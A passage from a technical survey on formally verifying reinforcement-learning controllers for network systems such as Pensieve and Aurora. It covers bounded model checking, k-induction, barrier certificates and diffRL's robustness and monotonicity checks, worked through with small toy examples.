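The states before position l give the controller time to adjust. For Pensieve, a state might count as not good if the buffer holds at least one chunk, recent downloads were fast and the controller still picks the lowest bitrate. A run of such states represents a short video watched at needlessly poor quality.

The engineer now has to choose how many steps to allow, which the original liveness property did not specify. A limit is natural for a video, which ends anyway. Eliyahu and colleagues argue that a limit often suits other systems too, because operators care if a sending rate stays too low for too long, even if it would eventually recover. A single unwanted state violates the safety property above but is not enough to violate bounded liveness. An engineer could turn bounded liveness into a safety property by adding a counter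 to the state. Kazak and colleagues mention this option for the requirement that DeepRM schedule jobs within a fixed number of steps. The state would then have to record the time since DeepRM last scheduled a job.

### Unrolling the network

The solvers from the previous section accept one network, one input condition P and one output condition Q. To fit a whole run into this format, whiRL places k copies of the policy side by side and treats them as a single larger network. The inputs of the copies are the states x₁ to xₖ. P requires the first state to be an initial one and each later state to follow from its predecessor. Q requires at least one state to be bad or, for liveness, none to be good. The copies share no connections, so only P and Q link them. Since the transition relation T can depend on the controller's action, P must refer to both inputs and outputs, which Marabou allows.

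Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate the encoding with the toy network from the earlier sections. Both inputs stay between −1 and 1. The environment raises each input by at most ½ after a positive output and lowers each by at most ½ after a zero or negative output. With k = 3, the combined network has six inputs and three outputs. Their sample requirement, that y stay below 10, is easy to meet because y never exceeds 4 for inputs in this range.

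The extra copies are more useful for checking a stricter requirement, such as that y must never exceed 3 when every run starts at (1, 1). The single-evaluation query in the previous section found a violation at (−0.3, −0.5). Three copies are not enough to reach it, because two transitions can lower each input only to 0, and y is at most 1 when neither input is negative. With four copies, the solver can find the run (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 0), (−0.3, −0.5), which has outputs −18, −9, −3 and 4. Each negative output allows the inputs to fall further, so the controller's own outputs lead to the violation.

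For controllers with a history, the transition relation also includes a sliding-window constraint. Aurora's history shifts by one place per decision, so two consecutive states must share nine of their ten sets of three measurements. Eight copies of the network without this constraint would have 240 free inputs. The constraint reduces these to 51, with 30 in the first state and three new ones in each of the next seven. This leaves the solver far fewer combinations to consider.

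The number of neurons still grows with every copy. If each copy has n ReLUs, k copies can have up to 2ᵏⁿ on/off patterns, compared with 2ⁿ for a single copy. Aurora's 48 ReLUs become 384 when k = 8, with up to about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ patterns. Eight decisions by Pensieve involve 3,072 neurons.

In practice the running time grows much more slowly than the worst case, but it still limits k severely. Eliyahu and colleagues ran a liveness query on Aurora using one processor thread. The query took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. For k = 9 the solver returned no answer within 24 hours. A bounded liveness query on Pensieve took about an hour for k = 8, despite the larger network. This is likely partly because Pensieve's runs start from a nearly fixed state, whereas Aurora's can start from any state.

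### What the user has to supply

A whiRL user provides six things. The table shows them for the two-delay controller and for one of Aurora's safety properties.

| Item | Two-delay controller | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | y = 0.6 − p + c | 30 inputs, 48 ReLUs, one output |
| Bounds on each input | 0 to 1 | for example, delay at least equal to the lowest delay so far |
| Initial states I | (0, 0) | every state |
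| Transition relation T | (p, c) leads to (c, d), for any d | history shifts by one place, new entry added |
| Bad states B (or good states G) | y < −0.3 | heavy loss throughout the history, delay near its minimum, output not negative |
| Number of states k | 3 | 1 is enough to find a violation |

The conditions should be linear or piecewise linear, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", because most solvers cannot handle anything else.

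Everything except the network and its input bounds requires human judgment, and mistakes are easy to make. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a later tool that unrolls the network in the same way. Yang et al. rechecked whiRL's four Aurora properties and got a different answer for one, finding a violation where whiRL had found none. They traced the difference to an incorrect encoding of the property in whiRL and report that whiRL's developers confirmed the mistake. The Aurora running times above are for this property, so they are for a query that differs slightly from the intended one.

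The proof checkers described in the previous section would not have caught this error, because they check the solver's answer to the formula it was given, and the formula was wrong. Yang and colleagues blame whiRL's requirement that users write conditions directly in the solver's programming interface. Reinfier instead offers a small language based on Python, in which a short loop can describe how each state follows from the last. It can also send the same property to several solvers. This helps guard against bugs in any one solver, but not against a wrongly written condition, since every solver would receive the same one.

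### Reusing work from one step to the next

Each time k increases, whiRL sends the solver a new, larger query. Kazak and colleagues suggested in 2019 that solvers could reuse work from smaller values of k. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019) describes a method that does so for controllers of physical systems. The method computes the exact set of outputs that the network can produce at one step and uses this set as the starting point for the next. On a pendulum controller, it found a violation at step 51 after about 30 minutes. The method was often much faster than bounded model checking with Reluplex.

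Exact sets can become very complicated, so many tools for physical systems replace them with simpler shapes such as boxes. This makes long runs practical to verify but loses information. For example, on the link where the delay changes by at most 0.5 per measurement, a run that starts from (0, 0) has a third state with p between 0 and 0.5 and c between 0 and 1. In the fourth state, both p and c can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A box records these two ranges but not the fact that p and c differ by at most 0.5. It therefore includes (1, 0), where y = −0.4, so the tool cannot prove that y stays above −0.3. A query over four linked copies can prove this because it includes the constraints between successive delays.

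*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool designed to combine the two approaches. By default, CLIPPER computes a box for each step. Where the boxes are too loose, it carries linear bounds across the whole run, so that later states remain tied to the starting point. If that is not enough, it splits the possible states partway through the run and checks the pieces separately. On 12 standard control engineering problems, with runs of 10 to 50 steps, CLIPPER completed its analysis of ten, including six of the eight whose requirements hold. It took 79 seconds on a 50-step vehicle problem, while two tools that encode the run as a mixed-integer program took about 66 minutes and four and a half hours. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, took 13 seconds. No tool solved the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables and 50 steps.

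These runs are several times longer than whiRL's, but CLIPPER relies on equations that give the next state up to a bounded disturbance, whereas the models of Aurora and Pensieve leave much of the environment's response unspecified. Amir and colleagues note that a state in such a system can have infinitely many successors. Step-by-step bounds soon stop being useful in these systems. In the original two-delay example, where the new delay can take any value, the box already covers the whole square at the third state. Marzari and colleagues observe that multi-step verification of reinforcement learning policies still has no standard benchmarks, so nobody has compared these methods systematically on network controllers.

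## Proving properties for runs of any length

Bounded model checking can refute a property, but it can prove one only for systems whose runs are always short. In other systems, a violation could occur just after the largest number of steps, k, that the solver was able to search.

Amir and colleagues built whiRL 2.0 to remove this limit, mainly by using k-induction. The solver searches for a short stretch of states that every violating run would have to contain somewhere, rather than following a run from its start. If no such stretch exists, no run of any length violates the property.

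### Liveness: ruling out k unwanted states in a row

Suppose a controller must keep returning to good states. A run that violates this requirement has a last good state, or none at all, and everything after that point is not good. It therefore contains k consecutive non-good states for every k. The k-induction query searches for such a stretch:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

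This is the cycle query from the previous section, except that the first state need not be an initial state and the stretch need not close a loop. If the answer is UNSAT, any k consecutive states in a run must include a good one, wherever the run starts. This result sets a deadline for reaching a good state, and it covers all infinite runs, including those that never repeat a state, which the cycle query misses.

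Suppose an engineer wants to be sure that the two-delay controller, with y = 0.6 − p + c, cannot run forever without raising its rate. A state is then good if y is positive, which means the delay has not just fallen by 0.6 or more.

- With k = 1, the answer is SAT. The solver could return (1, 0), where y = −0.4. One such state does not tell the engineer whether the controller can stay in such states forever.
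- With k = 2, the states are (p, c) and (c, d). Neither is good only if p − c ≥ 0.6 and c − d ≥ 0.6. Adding these gives p − d ≥ 1.2, which is impossible for two numbers between 0 and 1. The answer is UNSAT.

So the controller raises its rate at least once in any two consecutive decisions, however long it runs and however the delay behaves.

The proof depends on the measurement c that the two states share. Without the sliding-window constraint, the solver would return the pair (1, 0), (1, 0), in which both outputs are −0.4. This pair is spurious because the state after (1, 0) must have 0 as its previous delay. A larger k would not help, since the solver could repeat (1, 0) as often as necessary. The proof therefore needs the constraint, which the previous section presented as a way to shrink the search.

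The same query can check conditional requirements. Suppose Aurora should eventually speed up while network conditions stay excellent. A state is then not good if its whole history shows excellent conditions and the output is not positive. The necessary k and the running time both vary. One liveness proof for Aurora took a few seconds at k = 2, while another took about four and a half hours at k = 5.

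Suppose all inputs are bounded and all conditions use ≤ or ≥ rather than < or >. If no infinite run of non-good states exists, a compactness argument shows that some k will succeed, but it gives no upper bound on k.

### Safety: adding a base case

A run violates a safety property at its first bad state. The corresponding query looks for k consecutive states of which only the last is bad:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ₋₁) ∧ B(xₖ).

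UNSAT means that the first bad state of a run cannot come at position k or later. It does not rule out a bad state in the first k − 1 positions, because too few states precede them to form such a stretch. Bounded model checking from the initial states covers those positions and is the base case of the induction.

This example uses the link on which the delay never changes by more than 0.5 between measurements, and the requirement that y never fall below −0.3. With k = 1, the solver returns (1, 0) because nothing in the query excludes it. With k = 2, the delays in the second state are consecutive measurements on this link, so they differ by at most 0.5, y is at least 0.1, and the solver returns UNSAT. The base case only has to check the initial state (0, 0), where y = 0.6. The proof uses two copies of the network and covers runs of any length, whereas the proof with four linked copies in the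 previous section covered only runs of four states.

A SAT answer to a k-induction query is inconclusive if the stretch starts in a state that no real run reaches. For some true safety properties, this happens at every k. For example, suppose the delay on a link either stays the same or doubles, and never exceeds 1. A run that starts at (0, 0) stays there forever, with y = 0.6, so the requirement "y is at most 1" holds. But the solver can always return the state (0.5, 0.5) repeated k − 1 times, followed by (0.5, 1), where y = 1.1. Forbidding repeated states would not help, because the solver could instead return a stretch in which the delay keeps doubling from an arbitrarily small positive value.

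### How whiRL 2.0 combines the two searches

Nobody knows in advance whether a property holds, so whiRL 2.0 alternates between trying to refute it and trying to prove it:

1. Start with k = 1.
2. Run bounded model checking with k states. If the answer is SAT, report the counterexample and stop.
3. Run the k-induction query with the same k. If the answer is UNSAT, report that the property holds and stop.
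4. Otherwise, raise k by one and return to step 2, unless time has run out.

For safety properties, the failed searches in step 2 also supply the base case.

The procedure can run until the time limit even when the property is false. For example, the controller never slows down on the link whose delay always moves halfway towards 1, but bounded search finds no cycle there, and the k-induction query is satisfiable for every k.

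whiRL 2.0 keeps the bounded search of the original whiRL and adds modules for k-induction, invariant search and input abstraction. Another solver could take the place of Marabou. Amir and colleagues ran all their experiments on a six-core desktop computer. They used k-induction on Aurora and Pensieve but not on DeepRM, for which they relied on the other techniques.

### Invariants and the search for a tipping point

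The doubling link requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "Both delays are 0" is an invariant because it holds at (0, 0), and a delay of 0 remains 0 whether it stays the same or doubles. Since y is 0.6 whenever this condition holds, no bad state is reachable. Checking a proposed invariant requires reasoning about only a single transition, however long the runs are. Finding an invariant is harder, and no algorithm can do it for every system.

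whiRL 2.0 offers a limited, semi-automatic search. The user states a condition on the output and marks the relevant inputs, and the tool looks for the bound at which the query turns from UNSAT to SAT. Widening an input range can only add solutions, so as the range grows the answer changes at most once. Binary search can therefore locate the tipping point.

Suppose the engineer wants to know how far the delay can fall before the two-delay controller stops raising its rate. The query limits the fall p − c to at most f and requires an output of 0 or less. It is UNSAT for f = 0 and SAT for f = 1. The tool tries the midpoint, 0.5, and gets UNSAT, so the tipping point lies between 0.5 and 1. It then tries the midpoint of that interval, 0.75, and gets SAT, which lowers the upper bound to 0.75. After seven midpoint queries, the interval runs from 0.594 to 0.602 and contains the true value of 0.6.

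Each query halves the interval, so narrowing a range R to a precision η takes about log₂(R/η) queries. For a range of 10 and a precision of 0.01, that is log₂ 1000, or about 10. Making the result ten times more precise adds three or four queries. The total time depends mostly on how hard each query is to solve.

The search can also keep the inputs fixed and vary a bound on the output. When a requirement fails, this finds the nearest weaker requirement that holds. Amir and colleagues call this a search for the "2nd best" behavior in their conference slides. The two-delay controller violates "y is never below −0.3", but the search would show that y never falls below −0.4, up to the chosen precision. For Aurora, one template fixes the inputs to excellent network conditions and finds a limit on how sharply the controller can cut its rate. Another fixes the output to "do not slow down" and finds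 how heavy the loss must be before the controller always slows down.

Amir and colleagues call these bounds invariants, but they are a simple kind. They hold for every input in the range, whether or not a run can reach it, so the tool never has to check that a transition preserves them. The search would not find "both delays are 0" on the doubling link, because that condition depends on how runs start and continue.

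### Input abstraction

whiRL 2.0's input abstraction lets fields that seem irrelevant to a property take any value. Each abstract state then represents many real states, and one abstract state can lead to another if any real state in the first can lead to any real state in the second.

For example, the engineer might suspect that the two-delay controller raises its rate whenever the current delay is at least 0.5, regardless of the previous delay p. This is true because y is at least 0.6 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.1 for any p between 0 and 1. If the requirement is instead that the controller raise its rate whenever p is at most 0.5, dropping the restriction on p produces the spurious counterexample (1, 0). whiRL 2.0 then solves the original query, which is UNSAT.

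When a proof succeeds on an abstraction, it establishes a more general statement than the engineer needed. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues let processor and memory use take any value, and a single proof then covered three properties that they had previously checked separately. The user still has to guess which fields to drop.

### Barrier certificates

Control engineers have long used another kind of inductive proof. They look for a function V that assigns a number to each state, a little like a measure of remaining energy, and show that every step lowers it. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use functions that prove safety and liveness together. For constants α > β and ε > 0, V must meet three conditions:

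- V(x) ≤ β in every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the run reaches the goal, so the run cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. If V also has a lower limit, it cannot fall forever, so the run must eventually reach the goal.

For the two-delay controller, V = p − c is such a function. The goal is to raise the rate, and there are no unsafe states. Outside the goal, V is at least 0.6, so c is at most 0.4. In the next state V equals c − d, which is also at most 0.4, so V falls by at least 0.2 whatever the new delay d is. Since V cannot exceed 1, the controller can make at most three decisions in a row without raising its rate (with V at 1, 0.8 and 0.6). k-induction gave a tighter bound of one decision.

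Checking the certificate always involves a single step, however long the controller takes to reach its goal, so the solver needs only one copy of the policy and two copies of V. Mandal and colleagues studied a spacecraft that has to dock with another while staying under a speed limit. None of the policies they tried docked in fewer than 50 steps on average, which was too many for unrolling. The craft also often spiraled toward its target, which made it hard to find a property that k-induction could prove.

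They represented V by a second neural network and trained it together with the policy. Marabou then checked the conditions. If it found a counterexample, they added nearby points to the training data and trained again. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a broader research program in which a neural network learns the certificate from samples and a solver checks it on all states.

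The plain method produced a proof within 12 hours in only one of 25 attempts, for the smallest starting region, a square 2 meters wide. Mandal and colleagues did better after setting V by hand in the goal and unsafe states, which left less for the network to learn. They then chained several controllers, each steering the craft into the region the next one could handle. With five controllers, they covered a square 22 meters wide in just under six hours of computation.

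The proof guarantees that the system will eventually reach its goal, but gives no useful limit on how long that will take. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so V could in principle take ten million steps to fall by 1. The proof also applies to controllers they trained for the purpose, whereas whiRL 2.0 checks controllers that others have already trained.

### Training a controller for k-induction

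Much of the same team also tried to make k-induction work on the docking problem by changing the controller. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) started from a published policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For many starting regions, the solver found counterexamples at every k the team tested. In one, the craft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning around.

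They cut each hidden layer to 20 neurons, replaced tanh with ReLU and removed the speed readings from the inputs. They also rewrote the reward to measure distance as |x| + |y|, which a solver can handle more easily than straight-line distance. After retraining, the craft flew almost directly to its target. They then checked whether, after k steps, either this distance or a similar measure of speed had decreased. Speed cannot decrease forever, so the craft must eventually move closer.

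Mandal, Newell and colleagues divided the states into 71 regions, and the solver proved this in all of them. The value of k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3, and the slowest region took about 72 minutes. A craft that moves closer at some point may still never arrive, so a complete proof would also have to show that it keeps getting closer once it starts approaching. The researchers left this to future work. They call the certificates their most complete verification result.

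### Newer work, and its limits for networks

Researchers have since combined the two ideas. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, let the certificate rise by a small amount at each step, provided that after k steps it is no higher than before. With k = 1 this is an ordinary barrier certificate. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of the certificate over several future steps be lower than its current value. In one example, a controller is stable if its discount factor is above 1/3. The usual one-step condition could confirm this only above 0.81, and a two-step version above 0.62.

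These examples are mathematical models, robots and other physical systems. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use k-induction or a barrier certificate to verify a learned policy for a network or computer system, so the main results are still those of whiRL 2.0 from 2021.

The loosely modeled environment probably explains part of this gap. V would have to decrease for every response that a network's transition relation allows, and one bad measurement could raise it again. The two-delay controller has a certificate only because its requirement holds however the delay behaves.

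One promising approach applies to systems in which a larger state now never leads to a smaller one later. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) lists queuing systems among the examples. For such systems, checking certain extreme points is enough, instead of the whole state space, and Alavi et al. certified a road-traffic model with 1,000 state variables this way. But a learned controller can break this pattern. The two-delay controller sends more slowly when the previous delay was higher, so a longer queue now could lead to a shorter one later.

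Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, apply a barrier condition to packet queues but leave the learned policy unverified. A separate program checks each action before the network carries it out, and corrects it if necessary so that

current queue + largest possible arrivals − packets removed ≤ queue limit.

If a queue with a limit of 80 packets holds 60 and up to 30 more may arrive, the program must remove at least 10 to guarantee that the queue stays within its limit. The guarantee no longer holds if arrivals exceed the declared maximum or if no available action removes enough packets.

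Researchers also use inductive proofs for handwritten network code. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) proves two invariants of Karn's algorithm, which senders use to measure round-trip times. The proof can follow the logic of a short published algorithm, but a trained policy has no such algorithm.

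## Comparing the controller's actions on two related inputs

k-induction and barrier certificates extend a proof over time, but an engineer still has to decide which states count as bad. One such decision for Pensieve is that the controller must not pick its top bitrate when the buffer holds at most one chunk and recent throughput equals some low value. Zangooei and colleagues call a requirement like this a point property, because the engineer fixes both the input values and the action. A proof covers only the surroundings of the chosen values, and it helps only if something could go wrong there. Because reinforcement learning has no labeled right answers to draw on, every point needs an expert's judgment.

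Engineers often find it easier to say how two actions should compare than what either should be. An engineer may not know the right bitrate for a throughput of 2,000 kilobits per second, but does know that the bitrate should not drop when throughput rises and everything else stays the same. diffRL checks comparisons like this over whole ranges of inputs.

### Checks around one chosen input

Earlier work mostly compared the controller's decision on one fixed input with its decisions on other inputs. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska did this for Pensieve in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021). They encoded the network as a mixed-integer program, chose an input, and let each value vary by up to ε times the width of its normal range. They restricted the previous bitrate to the six values it can actually take. The solver then searched for a variation that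 would make the controller choose a different bitrate. They repeated the query with different values of ε to find the smallest one that allowed the decision to change, to a precision of 0.001.

The table shows the smallest ε that changed the controller's decision on each of two inputs. The first was an invented situation with constant throughput and an average buffer level, where the correct decision was known. The second came from the test data, and the network gave several bitrates a high probability for it.

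| Inputs that may vary | Clear case | Uncertain case |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 inputs | 0.081 | 0.042 |
| All throughput and download times | 0.200 | 0.062 |
| All throughput measurements | 0.288 | 0.085 |
| Buffer level only | 0.335 | 0.140 |

In the clear case, shifting every input by about 8 percent of its range changed the decision, and in the uncertain case about half that was enough. Each search took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

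Dethise and colleagues also let one group of inputs take any value, as if the player had lost those measurements. Wrong throughput values could change both decisions, but wrong sizes for the next chunk could not change either, even if the 750-kilobit version was listed as large as the 4,300-kilobit one. In another experiment, they fixed every input except the buffer level and throughput and mapped the resulting decisions exactly. Near the border between the two lowest bitrates, the controller keeps whichever of the two it chose last, which avoids needless switching.

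UINT, a framework that Huang, Lin and colleagues presented in 2023, also checks robustness around specific inputs, according to Zangooei and colleagues.

These results are precise but very local. A box that extends 8 percent of each input's range to either side, in all 25 inputs, makes up about 10⁻²⁰ of Pensieve's input space by volume. Volume is a crude measure because much of that space consists of measurements that no real connection would produce, but no realistic number of such boxes would cover a useful share of the space.

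Some of the earlier work was less local. Other researchers had noticed that Pensieve almost never chose 1,200 kilobits per second. Dethise and colleagues fixed the last four throughput measurements at that value, left the other inputs free, and proved that this bitrate never gets the highest score. The introduction to their paper states the result for every input, but the reported proof requires the throughput condition. "Point property" is therefore a slightly unfair label for this proof, although it still depends on conditions and an action picked in advance.

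### A requirement on pairs of inputs

diffRL considers an input x together with a shifted input x + s. The engineer sets a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ on the shift in each input, a function f that compares the two actions, and a tolerance d. The requirement is

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for all x in X and all s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ,

where π(x) is the policy's action on x, and X is the range of inputs in which the controller operates. Zangooei and colleagues call this a symbolic property, because x remains a variable throughout. They concentrate on two versions:

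- **Robustness.** Every input may shift by up to ε in either direction, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. Small measurement errors must not change the action by more than d.
- **Monotonicity.** Only one input may shift, and only upward, by up to ε. If the action should rise with that input, f(y, z) = y − z, so the action may fall by at most d. If the action should fall, f(y, z) = z − y.

The published definition of an increasing policy uses z − y, which would limit rises instead of falls. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's descriptions of individual properties give the right direction.

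The two-delay controller from the earlier sections, y = 0.6 − p + c, shows how a property of two related inputs differs from a point property. Suppose the output must never rise when the current delay c rises. The output changes by the same amount as c, so with d = 0 the controller violates this requirement at every input where c can rise. The solver could return (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4) as a counterexample, with outputs of 0.6 and 0.7. The controller satisfies the point property "raise the rate when both delays are 0", so checking that property does not reveal the flaw. Checking robustness does not reveal it either, because each delay can move the output by at most ε, so the controller passes with d = 2ε.

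With a tolerance of d = 0, every controller that chooses from a fixed set of actions and reacts to its inputs would fail a robustness check. Such a controller's input range contains a boundary between two actions, and an arbitrarily small shift in the input across that boundary changes the action by at least one level.

The same formula covers other comparisons. The engineer can shift several inputs together, for example to check that a sender slows down when loss and delay both rise. The engineer can also compare the policy with a trusted baseline to find inputs on which they disagree strongly. Extra constraints on X can remove cases in which the rule should not apply. If bandwidth rose steadily until the latest measurement, a sender might reasonably ignore that one lower reading, so the engineer can exclude such histories.

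### Two linked copies and one query per forbidden pair

To check a symbolic property, diffRL places two copies of the policy side by side. whiRL does much the same for two consecutive steps, but in diffRL the copies represent alternative inputs at the same moment. One copy receives x and the other x + s, and the solver can choose any x and s within their limits.

The solver needs the link between the inputs to prove a tight bound. If it bounded the two copies of the two-delay controller separately, each output could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 1.6, and the solver could only prove that the outputs differ by at most 2. With the link and a shift of at most 0.01 per delay, it can prove that they differ by at most 0.02.

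Before diffRL, Lin, He and colleagues had paired networks in this way in *NN4SysBench* (2024), building "dual models" of networks like Aurora's and Pensieve's as test problems for solvers. Alpha-Beta-CROWN took an average of 2 to 3 seconds for their monotonicity queries on congestion control, and 7 to 9 seconds for those on video. Their definition compares one output, which the user selects. That suits Aurora, which has only one output, but a higher score for one of Pensieve's six bitrates does not determine which bitrate Pensieve chooses.

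Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba (2023), in *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms*, compared the highest-scoring actions for the two inputs. They encoded both copies of the network in a single mixed-integer program, with 0-or-1 variables that identify the highest-scoring action in each copy. They could not enter these variables through the interfaces of the specialized neural network solvers, so they used Gurobi. Verifying a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons took less than a second, but larger networks could take hours.

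diffRL avoids the extra variables by naming the winners in advance. It lists every pair (i, j) that would violate the property if action i won in the first copy and action j in the second, and creates one query for each pair. Each query then needs only linear inequalities, like the single-decision queries that name a winner.

A small example shows how this works. A controller chooses between a low, a medium and a high bitrate, and its only input is a buffer level b between 0 and 1. The scores are 0 for low, 2b − 1.6 for medium and 1 − 2b for high. The controller therefore picks high when b is below 0.5, low between 0.5 and 0.8, and medium above 0.8. Suppose that a rise of up to 0.1 in the buffer level must never lower the bitrate. This forbids three pairs:

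- **High, then low.** The answer is SAT. At b = 0.45 high wins with a score of 0.1, and at b = 0.55 low wins with a score of 0.
- **High, then medium.** The answer is UNSAT. High needs a buffer level of at most 0.5 and medium needs at least 0.8, which is too large a gap for the shift.
- **Medium, then low.** The answer is SAT, but the only solution is b = 0.8 with a shift of 0. Medium and low tie there, so the controller's action does not really change.

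Checking the property one pair of actions at a time misses no violations. For any x and s, each copy selects an action. If the resulting pair violates the property, it is on the list and its query has a solution. Proving the property therefore requires showing only that every query on the list is UNSAT, while a single genuine counterexample refutes it. Because the queries are independent, one solver can settle those on which another runs out of time.

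The queries use ≥ rather than >, so the split is exact only if a tie counts as a win for every tied action. Counting ties this way cannot make a proof wrong, but it can produce a false counterexample like the last one above. This mostly happens when a property forbids changes between neighboring levels, since even a well-behaved controller passes through a tie whenever it moves up or down one level.

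### The number of queries

Suppose a controller has M actions in order, and the property forbids falls of d levels or more. A fall of exactly g levels can start from any of the top M − g actions, so it accounts for M − g pairs. Adding these up from g = d to g = M − 1 gives

(M − d) + (M − d − 1) + … + 1 = (M − d)(M − d + 1)/2.

Robustness forbids changes in either direction, which doubles the number. The table gives the counts for Pensieve and for two versions of CMARS, a controller that assigns radio capacity to groups of mobile users.

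| Controller | M | d | Queries, one direction | Queries, both directions | One direction, if a fall of exactly d were allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| CMARS | 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 21 |
| CMARS | 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 | 91 |

The experiments use a stricter condition than the definition. The condition f ≤ d allows a change of exactly d levels, and Zangooei and colleagues describe a violation as a change of more than d levels. But their six forbidden pairs for Pensieve include a fall from 720p to 240p, which is exactly three levels, so d = 3 in their experiments allows a change of at most two. The proofs remain valid under the definition, but a reported violation may be a change of exactly d levels, which the definition permits.

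The number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of actions, and a smaller tolerance raises it further. Forbidding every fall would take 15 queries for Pensieve and 435 for the larger version of CMARS.

The size of X is often a bigger obstacle than the number of pairs. Zangooei and colleagues therefore also ran queries that limit each input to the middle part of its range. For Pensieve's 25 inputs, the middle 80 percent of every range makes up about 0.4 percent of the input space by volume, and the middle 60 percent about three millionths. These regions are still much larger than a box around a single point, but they leave out extreme conditions, such as an empty buffer, where a bad decision may do the most harm.

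### Controllers with a continuous output

Aurora's network has one output, the mean of a normal distribution from which Aurora can draw its action. diffRL therefore compares the means of the two copies and does not need to list pairs of winners.

One requirement is that Aurora must not switch from speeding up to slowing down when the share of acknowledged packets rises. To find a violation, the solver looks for a mean of at least μ in the first copy and at most −μ in the second. Each mean needs its own bound because two means can be more than 2μ apart and still both raise the rate, as 0.9 and 0.3 do when μ = 0.25.

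Zangooei and colleagues set μ to half the distribution's standard deviation σ, so that a violation has a substantial chance of reversing the action. If the two draws are independent and the means are exactly μ and −μ, the chance of a positive action in the first copy and a negative one in the second is

Φ(μ/σ)² = Φ(0.5)² ≈ 0.69² ≈ 0.48,

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. They put this chance at about 40 percent, but their own formula gives 48 percent. Means further from zero make a reversal more likely.

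If Aurora runs deterministically, using the mean as its output, every violation is a reversal, though it may be a small one. Since σ is 0.5, μ is 0.25. With Aurora's step size of 0.025, an output of 0.25 raises the rate by only about 0.6 percent.

### What a controller can get away with

A controller that always takes the same action, such as a video player stuck at its lowest bitrate, satisfies every robustness and monotonicity property. Zangooei and colleagues reply that these properties are safety checks for controllers that already earn good rewards in training, not measures of effectiveness. This is reasonable, but it means that comparisons cannot replace requirements that demand or forbid a specific action. A player that always picks the top bitrate passes every comparison, yet it violates the rule against picking that bitrate when the buffer is nearly empty.

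The tolerance also means that checks on small shifts don't prove the same property for large ones. With no tolerance, if the bitrate never falls when throughput rises by up to 0.01, it never falls when throughput rises by 1, because that rise consists of a hundred small ones. With a tolerance, each small rise may lower the bitrate a little, and these falls can add up. The Pensieve checks use shifts of up to 0.01 and forbid falls of three levels or more. A controller could pass them and still drop from its highest bitrate to its lowest while throughput rises by little more than 0.02, by falling two levels, then two more, then one.

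The queries also cover only a single decision, and X includes histories that may never occur. Zangooei and colleagues argue that, as with an over-approximated transition relation, the extra cases do not weaken a proof. If a counterexample looks unrealistic, they suggest narrowing the input ranges or the shifts. But someone then has to decide what is realistic, which requires some of the expert judgment that symbolic properties were meant to avoid.

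The shift can be unrealistic too. Pensieve's throughput property raises the throughput measurements and leaves the download times unchanged. On a faster connection, the same chunk would also arrive sooner, so the shifted input describes a slightly larger chunk that took just as long. A controller that responds sensibly when throughput and download times change together could still fail a test that changes only throughput.

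## Results for video streaming

Two requirements for a video player are fairly obvious: it should not choose the lowest quality when downloads are fast and the buffer is well filled, or a high quality when downloads are slow and the buffer is almost empty. Verily and whiRL checked Pensieve against versions of both requirements, and whiRL 2.0 checked the second again. Each tool checked for a different kind of behavior on slow connections, which is why their three results seem to conflict.

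### Two inputs that depend on each other

Sixteen of Pensieve's 25 inputs are the throughputs and download times of the last eight chunks. Its six outputs are scores for the bitrates 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps).

The throughput and download time of a past chunk depend on each other because their product is the chunk's size. Four seconds of video at 4,300 kbps contain 17.2 megabits, so if the chunk arrived in 2 seconds, the throughput was 8.6 megabits per second. Without this constraint, a solver could combine a download time of 2 seconds with a throughput of 0.1 megabits per second. That would imply a chunk of 0.2 megabits, a sixth of the size of a four-second chunk at the lowest bitrate.

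Marabou, the solver inside Verily, accepts only linear constraints, so it cannot handle a product of two unknowns unless one of them is fixed. Kazak and colleagues therefore ran 160 queries for each property. Each query fixed the download times and limited the throughputs to a realistic range for those times.

This approach is good at finding violations but cannot prove that there are none, because it skips all other download times. Even if each of the eight downloads could take only one of two times, there would be 256 possible histories, more than the 160 queries could cover. Eliyahu and colleagues also fixed one of the two inputs in whiRL's queries, so their negative results don't rule out violations at other values of that input.

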